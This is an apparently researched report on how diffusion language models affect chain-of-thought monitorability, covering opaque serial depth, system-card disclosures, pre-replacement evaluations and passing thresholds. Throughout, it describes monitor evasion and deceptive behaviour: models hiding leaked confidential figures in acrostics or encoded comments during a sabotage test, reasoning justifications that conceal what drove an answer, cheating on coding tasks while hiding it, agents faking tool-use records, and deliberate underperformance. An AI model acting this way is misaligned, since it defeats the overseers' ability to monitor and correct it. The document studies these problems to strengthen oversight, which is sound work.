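The agreement on LLaDA and Dream is weaker than it appears in the table. Sheffield and colleagues suspect that even diffusion through tokens alone will produce much less legible reasoning than autoregressive decoding, because the whole text takes shape at once and its intermediate states look garbled. They expect the gap to widen if companies train such models heavily with reinforcement learning. They also consider a stricter rule that would allow only a few tokens per pass. They would accept one sentence at a time but find 10,000 tokens worrying, and they don't say where a 256-token canvas would fall. They left this rule out of their main definition because they don't currently expect it to make much difference.

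### A rule or an experiment

A developer has to choose an architecture before there is a model to test. Redwood Research's rule can be applied at that stage because it needs only the design, the training recipe and the planned deployment. An experiment like the one on DiffusionGemma comes after most of the money has been spent, when acting on a bad result is expensive.

The rule is also harder to game. Suppose a developer trains one network to translate a model's hidden activity into long passages of text and another to translate them back, then puts the pair between every two steps. Only text now passes between steps, and it may even read well. But if the translation is accurate enough, the system works just as it would if it passed the hidden activity directly. This design fails the third condition, since training has made the text an encoding of something else. A paraphrase test might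 not expose it, because a developer could train an encoding that survives rewording, as Sheffield and colleagues point out.

They also consider work like Engels and colleagues' worthwhile, but doubt that such methods can fully replace readable reasoning and predict that they will become less effective as models grow. They offer no evidence from larger diffusion models for this prediction. Engels and colleagues partly agree. They call their argument "not airtight" and warn that labelling translated vectors as readable risks mistaking deceptive reasoning for harmless reasoning. They also think that different training, such as a large amount of reinforcement learning on outcomes, could make the vectors much more opaque.

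Redwood Research's rule classifies a channel by its origin, not by what it carries. When researchers examined DiffusionGemma's vectors, they mostly found ordinary words, but the rule puts these vectors in the same class as hidden states that training never tied to words. It also accepts a chain of thought that reinforcement learning has made incomprehensible, as long as the developer started from natural language and didn't deliberately change what the tokens stand for. A developer who relied on the rule alone could therefore choose a model whose reasoning nobody can follow over one whose intermediate states are mostly legible.

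Researchers can also repeat an experiment after further training. If that training taught DiffusionGemma to hide information among its lower-ranked candidates, the restricted model's scores might fall, which would be a warning. The rule would miss this change because it would give the same result before and after the training.

Token mixtures create a practical problem even if every candidate is an ordinary word. With two candidates at each of ten positions, there are 1,024 possible sentences, and a reader can't tell from the list of candidates which of those sentences the model is using. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the possibilities multiply, but cite work on autoregressive models that reason with token mixtures, which found that only a few reasoning paths mattered. Engels and colleagues linked DiffusionGemma's competing candidates into whole sentences in the square-numbers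 example, but they warn that this may often be hard.

Which standard to use should depend on the decision being made. The experiments are better evidence about the released DiffusionGemma on tasks like those benchmarks, so 23,571 is the more informative figure. Someone deciding whether to scale up the design or train it much harder should plan around the larger figure, because the design allows that much unread computation and does not guarantee that the vectors will stay legible.

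### Depth beside behavioural tests

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends reporting both depth, which measures how much serial computation could go unread, and the results of a behavioural test of how much a monitor can infer from what a model did.

A high depth can be harmless. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an autoregressive model, stands out in Sheffield and colleagues' comparison because each of its 61 layers runs two normalisation routines with a depth of about 100 each, which add about 12,200 to the total. But each routine handles only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it could not carry out a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues treat the depth added by these routines as a flaw in their measure.

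A modest depth doesn't guarantee readable reasoning either. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of GPT-6 Astra, the company's current flagship model, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Yet Sheffield and colleagues, citing OpenAI's system card, report that Astra's chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than those of the company's earlier models. The cause is unclear, but they think greater depth may have contributed, since the models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, which would make Astra two or three times as deep as they were. Even if Astra's exact depth were known, only tests of the finished model could show how much harder its reasoning is to monitor.

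Behavioural tests cover only the tasks that researchers thought to try, and a model may reveal its reasoning on those tasks without needing to. Sheffield and colleagues argue that a model with little opaque depth can't easily stop doing so on tasks that require long serial work, whereas a model with high opaque depth can. So DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 could be equally monitorable today and still respond differently to training that discourages them from writing down incriminating reasoning.

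Researchers could also directly measure what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, but the result depends on how much effort they put into drawing out its abilities. They may miss some if they try too little, including any the model is deliberately hiding, and heavy fine-tuning may teach the model new ones.

Engels and colleagues propose this kind of measurement for DiffusionGemma, using problems that need several dependent steps, such as grade-school arithmetic or questions that chain facts together. If DiffusionGemma did much better than Gemma 4 when both had to answer without written reasoning, its extra depth would probably be helping it solve the problems. Repeating the test with a cautious sampler and only the top candidate kept in each vector would help show whether that benefit depends on the mixtures that the two standards classify differently.

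## What a system card should report before a model is replaced

AI developers often publish a system card or model card with a new model, describing what it can do, how they tested it and what they found. A developer could use this document to report a pre-replacement evaluation, which compares a diffusion model with the autoregressive model it will replace. Korbak and colleagues ask frontier developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability, and changing the decoding method is one such decision.

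The comparison of DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 is the closest thing so far to a pre-replacement evaluation, and Engels and colleagues hope it will serve as a template for later models. However, DiffusionGemma did not replace Gemma 4. Google describes the autoregressive Gemma 4 models as the standard for high-quality production output, and aims DiffusionGemma at people exploring uses where speed is critical.

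### What developers publish now

DiffusionGemma's model card lists the recommended decoding settings and shows that the model is less accurate than Gemma 4 26B A4B on 14 of 15 benchmarks. The card's safety section covers harmful content, such as hate speech and dangerous instructions, but gives no score for faithfulness or monitorability. Engels and colleagues published the monitor scores and depth figures separately, so a developer who reads only the card would not see them.

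OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has much more on monitorability. It uses the test suite by Guan and colleagues that Engels and colleagues also drew on, names the monitor model, plots scores against reasoning length, and uses transcripts to explain many of the differences. It also reports limitations, including cases where the monitor and the grader disagreed about what counted as misbehaviour.

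Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose. They looked for five indicators, one of which is whether qualified outsiders can examine the raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture. The table gives their findings on the other four:

| Indicator | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
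|---|---|---|---|
| Can people read the reasoning? | Evidence of legibility | Evidence of legibility | Legibility scores of the kind the audit recommends |
| Is it faithful? | Some tests | Scores for unfaithful thinking | No systematic results in its safety reports |
| How much harmful behaviour evades the monitor? | Ordinary and adversarial tests | Adversarial tests | Tests including planted temptations |
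| How much does reading the reasoning help? | Reasoning, actions, or both | With and without reasoning on a sabotage test | Reasoning, actions, or both |

Each of the five indicators has been reported by at least one company, but no company covers all five. The companies use different definitions and mostly private tests, so outsiders can't easily compare or reproduce the scores. A diffusion model's card would also have to cover how the model decodes and when it settled on its answer, which none of the five indicators specifically addresses.

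### What the evaluation should contain

In the table below, "new" marks a proposal with no precedent in those cards, the audit or the work on DiffusionGemma.

| What to report | Why | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Canvas and block length, usual and maximum steps, sampler, and whether it can revise tokens | Each can change when an answer settles | DiffusionGemma's model card gives most of these |
| Results for the outgoing model and for the matched baseline | The outgoing model shows the effect of the whole replacement, and the baseline shows how much is due to diffusion | Engels and colleagues used the baseline; requiring both is new |
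| Reasoning length and task accuracy | Either can change a monitor's score | OpenAI for length; DiffusionGemma's card for accuracy |
| Answer-first rate and backfill, measured within a canvas | They show how much of the reasoning came after the answer | New in a system card |
| Truncation, perturbation, paraphrase and filler results, with their controls | They test whether the answer depends on the reasoning | Davies and Bearman ask for a similar set; the diffusion versions are new |
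| Monitor scores within one canvas and across several | Reasoning is sequential only from one canvas to the next | Engels and colleagues report the second and propose the first |
| What the monitor read | A score may not hold for a monitor with different access | OpenAI compares three levels of access |
| Opaque serial depth, with the states between steps counted as readable and then as unreadable | The two figures can lead to opposite conclusions | Engels and colleagues give both |
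| Excluded datasets, with reasons | Readers need to know which behaviours remain untested | Engels and colleagues, and OpenAI |
| Confidence intervals for differences, and the largest difference the developer would accept | Similar scores can hide a large difference | Engels and colleagues give an interval for each score; the rest is new |

The outgoing model and the matched baseline may be different models. Suppose a company replaces a large autoregressive model that has a monitor score of 0.80 with a diffusion model that scores 0.68. The matched baseline is the smaller autoregressive model that the diffusion model was built from, and it scores 0.70. The replacement lowers the score by 0.12, but diffusion may account for only 0.02 of that, and the switch to a smaller model for the other 0.10.

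A system card should compare the old and new models both at the settings people will use and with reasoning of equal length. At medium reasoning effort, OpenAI found that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in almost every test environment. Astra's reasoning was much shorter at that setting, and it more often wrote almost none. When both models' reasoning was long and equal in length, the gap largely closed in three environments but remained in two others. In one of those two, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them as if they were independent of that opinion. The medium-effort comparison shows how monitorable the model would be in practice, while the matched comparison shows how much of the decline comes from shorter reasoning. DiffusionGemma has no adjustable thinking budget, so testers would have to group its responses by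 length after generating them.

Accuracy can distort the comparison too. DiffusionGemma solved 69.1% of the problems in the AIME 2026 math competition, and its baseline solved 88.3%. A model that fails more often may also mention fewer of the theorems a process test looks for. Its monitor score would then drop even if its chain of thought left out none of the reasoning it used. Reporting a separate score for the questions both models answered correctly, along with the score for the full set, would help show whether this happened.

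Changing what the monitor can read can change which model scores higher. Astra scored lower than Sol when the monitor read only the reasoning, and generally lower when it read everything, but higher when it read only actions and outputs. A card with only the last result would have shown an improvement. Part of that improvement came from a sabotage test in which both models leaked the same confidential figures. Sol hid them subtly, in places such as acrostics and image captions, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments. Astra scored higher on this test because it hid the leak less well, which a reader could learn only from the examples.

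For a diffusion model, the card should report the score measured with the same access that the deployed monitor will have. A good result from a monitor that reads every intermediate canvas is little evidence that a monitor will do well when it reads only the finished text. Davies and Bearman likewise ask developers to disclose important differences between the monitoring they tested and the monitoring they use.

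A system card should report counts alongside scores. OpenAI treats a result as unreliable if an outcome-property test has fewer than three cases of the behaviour, or if an intervention has a detectable effect in fewer than 10% of cases. Even three cases are very few. If a monitor catches two of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 9% to 99%. The card should also report the number of attempts when a dataset contains no misbehaviour. If a model never lies in 300 independent attempts, its rate of lying on that test is probably below 1%, but the test provides no evidence about whether the monitor would catch a lie.

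The system card should also report how well the model can control its reasoning when told to, for instance by avoiding certain words. OpenAI measures this as a warning sign, because a model that can reshape its reasoning on request might also be able to disguise it. Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1% when their chains of thought were 750 to 1,250 tokens long. Engels and colleagues suggest running such a test on DiffusionGemma, which may control its output much better than ordinary reasoning models control their reasoning. Its ability to go back and replace a forbidden word could plausibly help.

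A system card should also report whether training put pressure on the model's reasoning. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise Astra's chain of thought directly. Sheffield and colleagues also want companies to disclose when they train a model on the outputs of one with high opaque depth, since the new model could inherit abilities such as hiding information in ordinary text. Their rule would cover an autoregressive model trained on DiffusionGemma's responses.

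### A specimen table

Suppose a company uses an autoregressive model called Heron to check expense claims, and wants to replace it with Heron-D, a diffusion model made from the same weights. Heron is both the outgoing model and the matched baseline. To test the monitor, the company removes the receipts from some claims. The monitor reads each finished response and has to flag it if the model says it read a missing receipt. Each score comes from 1,500 false responses and 1,500 honest ones. The models and all the numbers are invented.

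| Invented example | Heron | Heron-D | Difference in score, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Left to right | 256-token canvas, at most 48 steps, revisable tokens | |
| Expense claims judged correctly | 91% | 90% | |
| Median reasoning length | 210 tokens | 180 tokens | |
| Answer-first responses within one canvas | 0% | 46% | |
| Answers that follow a pinned mistake | 58% | 31% | |
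| Monitor score, several canvases | 0.78 | 0.77 | −0.01 (−0.04 to +0.02) |
| **Monitor score, one canvas** | **0.74** | **0.52** | **−0.22 (−0.25 to −0.19)** |
| Depth relative to Heron, states between steps readable | 1 | 1.1 | |
| Depth relative to Heron, states between steps unreadable | 1 | 27 | |
| Datasets excluded for too little misbehaviour | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | |

Heron has no canvas, so its single-canvas score comes from responses of at most 256 tokens. The company decided in advance that it would accept a difference of up to 0.05. Heron-D would pass if the row in bold were left out, because the whole interval for several canvases is within that limit. Neither the answer-first rate nor the pinned mistakes show how many lies the monitor would miss, though they might worry a careful reader.

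The monitor leaves 92% of honest responses unflagged in every condition. Across several canvases, its sensitivity (the share of false responses it catches) is 85% for Heron and 84% for Heron-D. Within one canvas, its sensitivity is 80% for Heron and 56% for Heron-D. If the company had only the results for several canvases, it would expect the monitor to miss 150 of every 1,000 false responses from Heron and 160 of every 1,000 from Heron-D.

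However, expense claims are short. If 800 of those 1,000 false responses fit on one canvas, the monitor misses 190 from Heron and 384 from Heron-D. If only 50 fit, it misses about 153 from Heron and 174 from Heron-D. The card should therefore include a new item, the share of real responses that fit on one canvas. Without it, a reader can't tell which of the two monitor scores matters more.

### When to test again

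The same weights can behave very differently under other settings. For example, LLaDA-8B typically backfilled much less on longer canvases, so a test at one length can't replace a test at another. Engels and colleagues warn that their findings depend heavily on DiffusionGemma's architecture and training, including how its self-conditioning vectors stay close to the embeddings of likely tokens. They also expect that later models may have much longer canvases, which would allow more complex reasoning within a single canvas.

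Further training is another reason to retest. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning, so a test of an early version could have missed much of the change.

Redwood Research proposes that outside experts review evidence on monitorability regularly, for example every six months, and potentially whenever a new architecture or training method significantly increases opaque serial depth. Its proposal covers models at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier, including those that companies use only internally. The more specific conditions below are new:

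| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Canvas length, block length, steps, sampler or temperature | Commitment order, faithfulness tests and monitor scores, plus depth if the canvas or maximum number of steps changes |
| What passes between denoising steps | Everything |
| Further training | All the behavioural tests, and the judgement of which intermediate states are readable |
| The monitor's model, instructions or access | Monitor scores |
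| Real responses become much shorter or longer | Monitor scores at the new lengths |

After each small adjustment, a developer could first rerun a fixed sample of the evaluation, then run the rest only if a result changes by more than a preset limit. The sample must include single-canvas responses and be large enough to detect a change of that size.

Open models complicate this because the developer doesn't control how people run them. DiffusionGemma's card recommends one sampling configuration for every use, but anyone with the weights can choose another. The model's page listed about 1.95 million downloads in one month. Google DeepMind can't test every configuration, but it could publish the test code and results for a few likely ones. Companies that choose different settings would have to run the tests themselves.

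### Cost, secrecy and gaming

The two rows of monitor scores in the specimen require at least 12,000 responses and as many monitor judgements. Truncation and perturbation tests add several edited runs for each response. Davies and Bearman expect their indicators to cost relatively little because companies already publish safety evaluations, but most of the diffusion tests would need new software and more computation.

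A developer can save money by doing the cheapest checks first. It can calculate depth before training and get commitment order from logs of ordinary runs. If those results are worrying, the developer can change the design before paying for the full set of tests.

None of this requires publishing the model's raw reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, does not recommend public disclosure of internal reasoning in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), so that developers don't come under pressure to tidy it up for readers. Davies and Bearman add that competitors could train on it and that it may contain dangerous information missing from the final answer. They would give access to governments, accredited researchers and other qualified outsiders. Companies have already shared internal models and raw chains of thought with METR, a non-profit evaluator,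 in a pilot risk assessment. Intermediate canvases need the same protection, because they can contain text that the model later replaced.

Architecture is harder to share safely. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic says it would generally try to give external evaluators architectural information that is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns that the risk of leaks is high. Redwood Research suggests that evaluators could verify depth without seeing the design by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements. If the company publishes its model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, Sheffield and colleagues recommend that it put equal effort into finding a shallow circuit for each model. Otherwise, the ratio might only reflect more careful work on one of them.

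A company that wants to keep its canvas length secret could publish separate monitor scores for single-canvas and multi-canvas responses, with the share of each in real use, and let an outside evaluator confirm that the responses were grouped correctly. Readers could not reproduce the test, but they would still learn how monitorable the deployed model is.

Publishing a score also gives developers a reason to train towards it. Davies and Bearman leave the choice of tests open, partly to make the tests harder to game, but this makes companies harder to compare. A developer could instead use a public test for comparison while an outside evaluator runs a private one with different questions. If scores rose only on the public test, the model would probably have learned that test without becoming easier to monitor.

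Some figures can improve without any training. A developer could lower a model's answer-first rate by decoding in short blocks, as in Kim and Choi's experiment, even if the reasoning had no more influence on the answer than before. Suppose shorter blocks cut Heron-D's answer-first rate in the specimen from 46% to 5%, but its answers still followed only 31% of pinned mistakes. The lower rate would then be weak evidence that the model's reasoning had become more faithful.

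Training on the reasoning itself is riskier. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in a chain of thought can teach a model to hide its intentions while continuing the behaviour. If a developer rewarded Heron-D for reasoning that the developer's own monitor rated harmless, the model could learn not to mention the missing receipt and still approve the claim. The card should therefore state whether the test questions or the monitor's ratings were used in training, and an outside evaluator should check the model's reasoning with a monitor that the developer did not use in training.

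## What thresholds the 2025 position paper implies

Korbak and colleagues set no numerical threshold in their July 2025 position paper. They write that it is unclear what level of monitorability is enough to ensure safety in a given domain, but their recommendations suggest some ways a developer could choose a passing score for a pre-replacement evaluation.

### What the paper recommends

Korbak and colleagues ask frontier developers to do three things:

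1. Develop standard evaluations that show when a chain of thought is monitorable enough.
2. Publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards, for as long as the evaluations are useful for safety.
3. Consider the scores when deciding whether to train or deploy a model.

The 2025 position paper recommends that developers base training and deployment decisions on an overall assessment of risk, which includes monitorability, the monitor's performance, and the model's tendency to misbehave. For example, a developer might consider whether to proceed with a new architecture that lacks a monitorable chain of thought, and document its decision in the system card if it deploys the model. If monitorability falls during training, the developer might return to an earlier checkpoint. If supervising a model's reasoning made the model much better aligned but slightly less monitorable, the developer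 might decide that the loss was justified.

The architecture example is the closest to a switch to diffusion, but a developer could follow it exactly and still deploy a model that nobody can monitor. The authors include employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, but they wrote as individuals, so their recommendations don't bind those companies.

Since then, developers have gained a shared measure of monitorability but no passing score. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets in OpenAI's monitorability suite, with code that computes the score. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must report their evaluations and safety measures to the EU's AI Office by the time a model reaches the market.

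The three rules below are inferences from the position paper. Its authors state none of them.

| Inferred rule | What it builds on |
|---|---|
| No material loss against the replaced model | The example of going back to an earlier checkpoint when monitorability falls |
| Enough monitorability for the safety argument that relies on it | The authors' open question of when developers can rely on a chain of thought for safety |
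| No dangerous task within reach without readable reasoning | The claim that models have to write out their reasoning to finish hard tasks |

### No material loss against the replaced model

This rule has four premises:

1. The old model was monitorable enough for its use.
2. The new model will do the same work under the same monitor, and is no more dangerous.
3. The monitor score reflects the monitorability that matters for that work.
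4. A loss below some set amount would not make the use unsafe.

If all four hold, the developer can replace the old model once tests show that the loss is below that amount.

Suppose the old model scores 0.80 and the new one 0.77, and the developer decided in advance to tolerate a loss of 0.05. The measured loss of 0.03 is within the limit. But the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.09 to +0.03. Because this includes both zero and losses above the limit, the test hasn't established that there is any loss or that the loss is tolerable. If the true loss were 0.05, a test of this size would measure a loss of 0.03 or less about 26% of the time.

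To pass, the new model's interval must lie entirely above −0.05. With the same measured loss, the interval would have to be a third as wide, which takes about nine times as many questions. Even then, a model with a true loss of 0.03 would pass only half the time, because chance would push its measured loss above 0.03 in the other half. For that model to have a 90% chance of passing, the test would need about 25 times the original number of questions.

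The developer could instead reject the new model only if a test proves that the loss is too large. The model in this example would then pass, but so would almost any model tested on few enough questions.

The tolerance also needs a justification. Suppose the score is sensitivity times specificity, and the monitor leaves 92% of honest responses unflagged at every score. It misses about 130 of every 1,000 violations at a score of 0.80, 185 at 0.75, and 228 at 0.71, the bottom of the interval. Tolerating a loss of 0.05 therefore means accepting about 40% more missed violations. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each missed violation does, which the score doesn't measure.

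Premise 1 is the weakest. If nobody established that the old model was monitorable enough, the rule allows one hard-to-monitor model to replace another. The rule would also block a drop from 0.95 to 0.85 in a use where 0.70 would be enough. Small losses could also add up. Five replacements that each lose 0.04 would lower the score from 0.80 to 0.60, even if each one passed a test large enough to satisfy the rule. Comparing every new model with the same early model would prevent this gradual decline, but the early model's score would still need its own justification.

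### Enough monitorability for the safety argument that relies on it

A safety case is a developer's step-by-step argument that its AI system probably won't cause a catastrophe. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) calls monitorability "a core pillar" of OpenAI's safety cases.

Different types of safety case need different amounts of monitorability. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) describes two types that could use a monitor. In a control case, the developer argues that it would stop the model from causing harm, so the monitor has to work throughout deployment. In a trustworthiness case, the developer argues that the model would not choose to cause harm, so the monitor has to work only during pre-release testing.

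For a control case, the rule has three premises:

1. The safety case assumes that the monitor catches at least a certain share of a certain behaviour.
2. Tests show that it does, with the access and response lengths of real use.
3. The model can't evade the monitor more successfully in deployment than it did in the tests.

Suppose Heron-D, the invented diffusion model that checks expense claims, is used at a company whose auditors later catch enough bad claims that the monitor can miss up to 250 of every 1,000 false responses. With the same model and the same two monitor scores, Heron-D fails if 800 of those responses fit on a single canvas, because the monitor misses 384, but passes if only 50 do, because the monitor misses 174.

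The tolerable rate of false alarms also depends on what happens after a flag. Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful where generating another response takes little computation. Heron-D's monitor flags 8% of honest responses. If the system generates another response after each flag, it uses about 9% more computation. If an employee has to review each flag, there are 8,000 reviews for every 100,000 honest responses.

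A developer also cannot assume that a monitor does better when it can read the reasoning. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations by GPT-6 Astra in a simulation. The monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI's system card does not give the number of cases or explain why the monitor did worse, and models from the same family may share blind spots. Still, a safety case that assumed 81% detection, based on the actions-only result, would have been wrong for the monitor that also read the reasoning, which caught 49%.

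Premise 3 is the difficult part of this rule. Schulz argues that testers should help the model try to evade the monitor, for instance by explaining how the monitor works, suggesting ways to hide reasoning and giving it unmonitored space to plan. For a control case, he would treat a model as able to evade if any prompt lets it, because a widely deployed model will probably come across descriptions of ways to evade monitoring. Further training is harder to judge, because enough reinforcement learning against a monitor can teach current models to evade it completely, and no model would pass if testers could train it without limit. The developer has to decide how much training is a fair test, and Schulz says it is an open problem how to compare that training with the pressure of the model's real training. A model might also hide its ability to evade.

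### No dangerous task within reach without readable reasoning

Schulz proposes a safety case in two parts. The developer first shows that the model can't do anything catastrophic without its chain of thought, then shows that a monitor would catch dangerous reasoning within it. As a rule for replacing a model, the argument runs:

1. The severe harms in question all require difficult tasks.
2. The model fails those tasks when it can't write out its reasoning.
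3. When it does write out its reasoning, the monitor understands it and catches the plan.

The argument doesn't require the reasoning to be faithful in every respect. Some steps can be irrelevant or invented, as long as the model can't plan the harm without the monitor noticing.

To check premise 2, testers run their usual tests of dangerous abilities with the chain of thought blocked. Schulz warns that the model may reason in its answer instead, which makes it look more capable without a chain of thought than it is. Schulz also warns that testers may fail to bring out the model's full ability, for example because the model deliberately does badly or because they don't let it produce filler tokens, which it could use for computation.

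The second error is easy to make on a diffusion model. If testers gave DiffusionGemma a single denoising step and only enough positions for the answer, they would remove resources it normally has. A safer test would allow all 256 positions, up to 48 steps and the self-conditioning vectors, and keep only the reasoning text off the canvas. If the model still completed a dangerous task, the developer could not rely on the finished text to reveal the plan. The developer might be able to rely on the intermediate predictions, but only if the deployed monitor reads them and tests show that it interprets them correctly.

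Korbak and colleagues themselves question premise 1. They think many of the most severe harms probably require difficult reasoning, but they call this an open question. They also expect harmful actions to require less reasoning as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes tasks. For example, a model authorised to make payments could approve a fraudulent one without elaborate planning.

The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) adds an example from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents faked records of their tool use. Its author had assumed that a model would need to work out a complete escape plan in hidden reasoning. After the attack, the author thought the model might only need to work out how to fake such records, and that faking them could then let it do more reasoning unmonitored.

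The range of tasks that require written reasoning is probably also shrinking. Pachocki and colleagues found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model predicts text more accurately, and that some architectural changes also help. They expect reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent. The rule would therefore eventually stop some autoregressive models too. A developer might see that as the rule's purpose or as a reason to reject it.

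### Computation depth as a yardstick

In September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs some layers several times before producing each token. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry, though the 2025 position paper contains no such redline.

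Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the position paper, replied on X. The forum post about Astra quotes him as saying that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also said that monitorability was getting worse for reasons unrelated to architecture.

Two other co-authors were less reassured by limits of this kind. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, welcomed the disclosure but said that Astra might have a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, citing experts on circuit complexity, argued that a limit on depth is of little use unless it is very low. The co-authors therefore disagreed about which architectures are acceptable.

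Even a factor of two could matter. The forum post cites an estimate that multiplying a model's number of layers by 1.3 doubles the length of the tasks it can do without written reasoning. If that held, twice the layers would allow tasks about six times as long. The estimate is uncertain, though, and according to the post, repeating the same layers would probably help less than adding new ones.

By the factor-of-two yardstick, DiffusionGemma passes if the states between denoising steps count as readable (1.1 times its baseline's depth) and fails if they don't (28.6 times). The maximum number of steps is also the kind of adjustable setting that worries Greenblatt, since anyone with the weights can raise it. If every step adds the same depth, going from 48 to 96 steps would raise the larger figure to about 57 times the baseline, without further training.

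The one numerical limit in this debate was set for a different purpose. The post about Astra quotes Fabien Roger, who counts an AI system as relying primarily on text if it performs no more than 100,000 serial operations between one readable word and the next. By his count, one pass through GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, so a model could loop 250 times and still qualify. Google DeepMind's calculator gives 5,728 for the much smaller Gemma 3 1B, so Roger's limit would be much stricter under that method.

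Redwood Research also stops short of a number. It asks companies to disclose externally verified information about how far their architectures allow reasoning or communication between models outside readable text. It also asks each company to publish a policy that states:

- which kinds of architecture it thinks could reduce monitorability
- what evidence would persuade it that a particular design does not
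- how it plans to trade performance against monitorability

A developer considering diffusion would then have to commit to a standard publicly, ideally before seeing how its model scored.

Redwood Research suggests measuring, instead of or alongside depth, how much a design improves a model's abilities without written reasoning compared with its abilities overall. Suppose that in past models a 10-point gain overall came with a 4-point gain without written reasoning. A diffusion model that gained 10 points overall and 9 without written reasoning would stand out, even if people disagreed about its depth.

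The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, "all else equal", until interpretability methods provide similar insight. That condition rarely holds. The main attraction of diffusion is speed, and the recommendation doesn't specify how much monitorability developers should give up for it.

### The case against fixed thresholds

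Korbak and colleagues warn against firm commitments to preserve monitorability in its current form. They find it plausible, though far from clear, that supervising a model's reasoning could substantially improve its alignment, and an unconditional commitment might rule out such supervision. A rule against any loss of monitorability would conflict with their example of accepting a small loss for a large gain in alignment.

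Lost efficiency is another problem. The forum post *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* describes a "monitorability tax", the efficiency that a company gives up by using more monitorable models. No company wants to be the only one giving it up. If one developer kept a slower autoregressive model because a diffusion model had missed its threshold, customers might move to a competitor with no threshold, and overall monitorability might not improve.

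A threshold could instead depend on what the developer's monitor can catch. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, another forum post, uses "neuralese" for reasoning in hidden vectors. It proposes that companies deploy a model, even internally, only if testers have tried hard to get it to complete sophisticated sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it, and have failed. The monitor may use any interpretability method that the company uses in practice. A diffusion model could pass with the help of a monitor that reads its intermediate canvases, provided the company also monitors them in practice.

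A reply to the post objects that the company would face this decision after spending heavily on training, when it wanted to release the model. Its staff would argue over whether the testing had been fair, and the pressure would always favour deployment. The tests would also cover only the kinds of sabotage people knew to look for. The reply proposes adding a rule about architecture, or having companies publish their results without a passing mark. A further comment counters that it is easier to get a design dropped once there is evidence that it harms monitorability.

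The objection about timing is weaker for a diffusion model converted from an autoregressive one. Converting Gemma 4 took relatively little training, and the original model remains usable. A developer can therefore abandon a failed conversion without losing most of its investment.

Developers may also be able to repair a model that misses a threshold. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for reasoning that makes its output more predictable. For a prompt $x$, the model $\pi$ writes $n$ chains of thought, $z_1$ to $z_n$, each with its own output. The reward for a chain $z$ with output $o$, which is $|o|$ tokens long, is

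$$r = \frac{1}{|o|}\left[\log \pi(o \mid x, z) - \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(o \mid x, z_k)\right)\right]$$

Suppose a model writes four chains, and the one-token answer "29" has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.3 after each of the others. The average is 0.45, so the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. If "29" had a probability of 0.9 after every chain, the reward would be zero, because its own chain would give no extra information about the answer. A second part of the training discourages the model from giving its words private meanings by penalising it for changing which outputs follow a given chain.

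In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues first trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, which lowered its monitorability as rated by another model from 0 to 4. They then applied their method to the shortened model:

| Benchmark | Original score | After shortening | Share of loss recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.794 | 3.480 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.958 | 3.872 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
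| AIME | 3.869 | 3.628 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

The training used questions from GPQA, and the model recovered less on the other two benchmarks. A developer that repaired a model on one kind of task would therefore have to test it on others.

Another experiment shows why a single score makes a poor threshold. Anwar and colleagues started with a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned to cheat on coding problems and hide it from a monitor, then compared their method with and without the penalty:

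| Version | Cheating caught | False alarms | Problems properly solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 1.4% | 2.9% | 11.2% |
| Repaired without the penalty | 54.5% | 20.1% | 20.7% |
| Repaired with the penalty | 37.4% | 3.9% | 48.6% |

Sensitivity times specificity is about 0.44 without the penalty and 0.36 with it. A threshold of 0.40 would therefore accept the version without the penalty, which solves fewer than half as many problems and raises five times as many false alarms. It would reject the version with the penalty, which Anwar and colleagues consider more useful to monitor.

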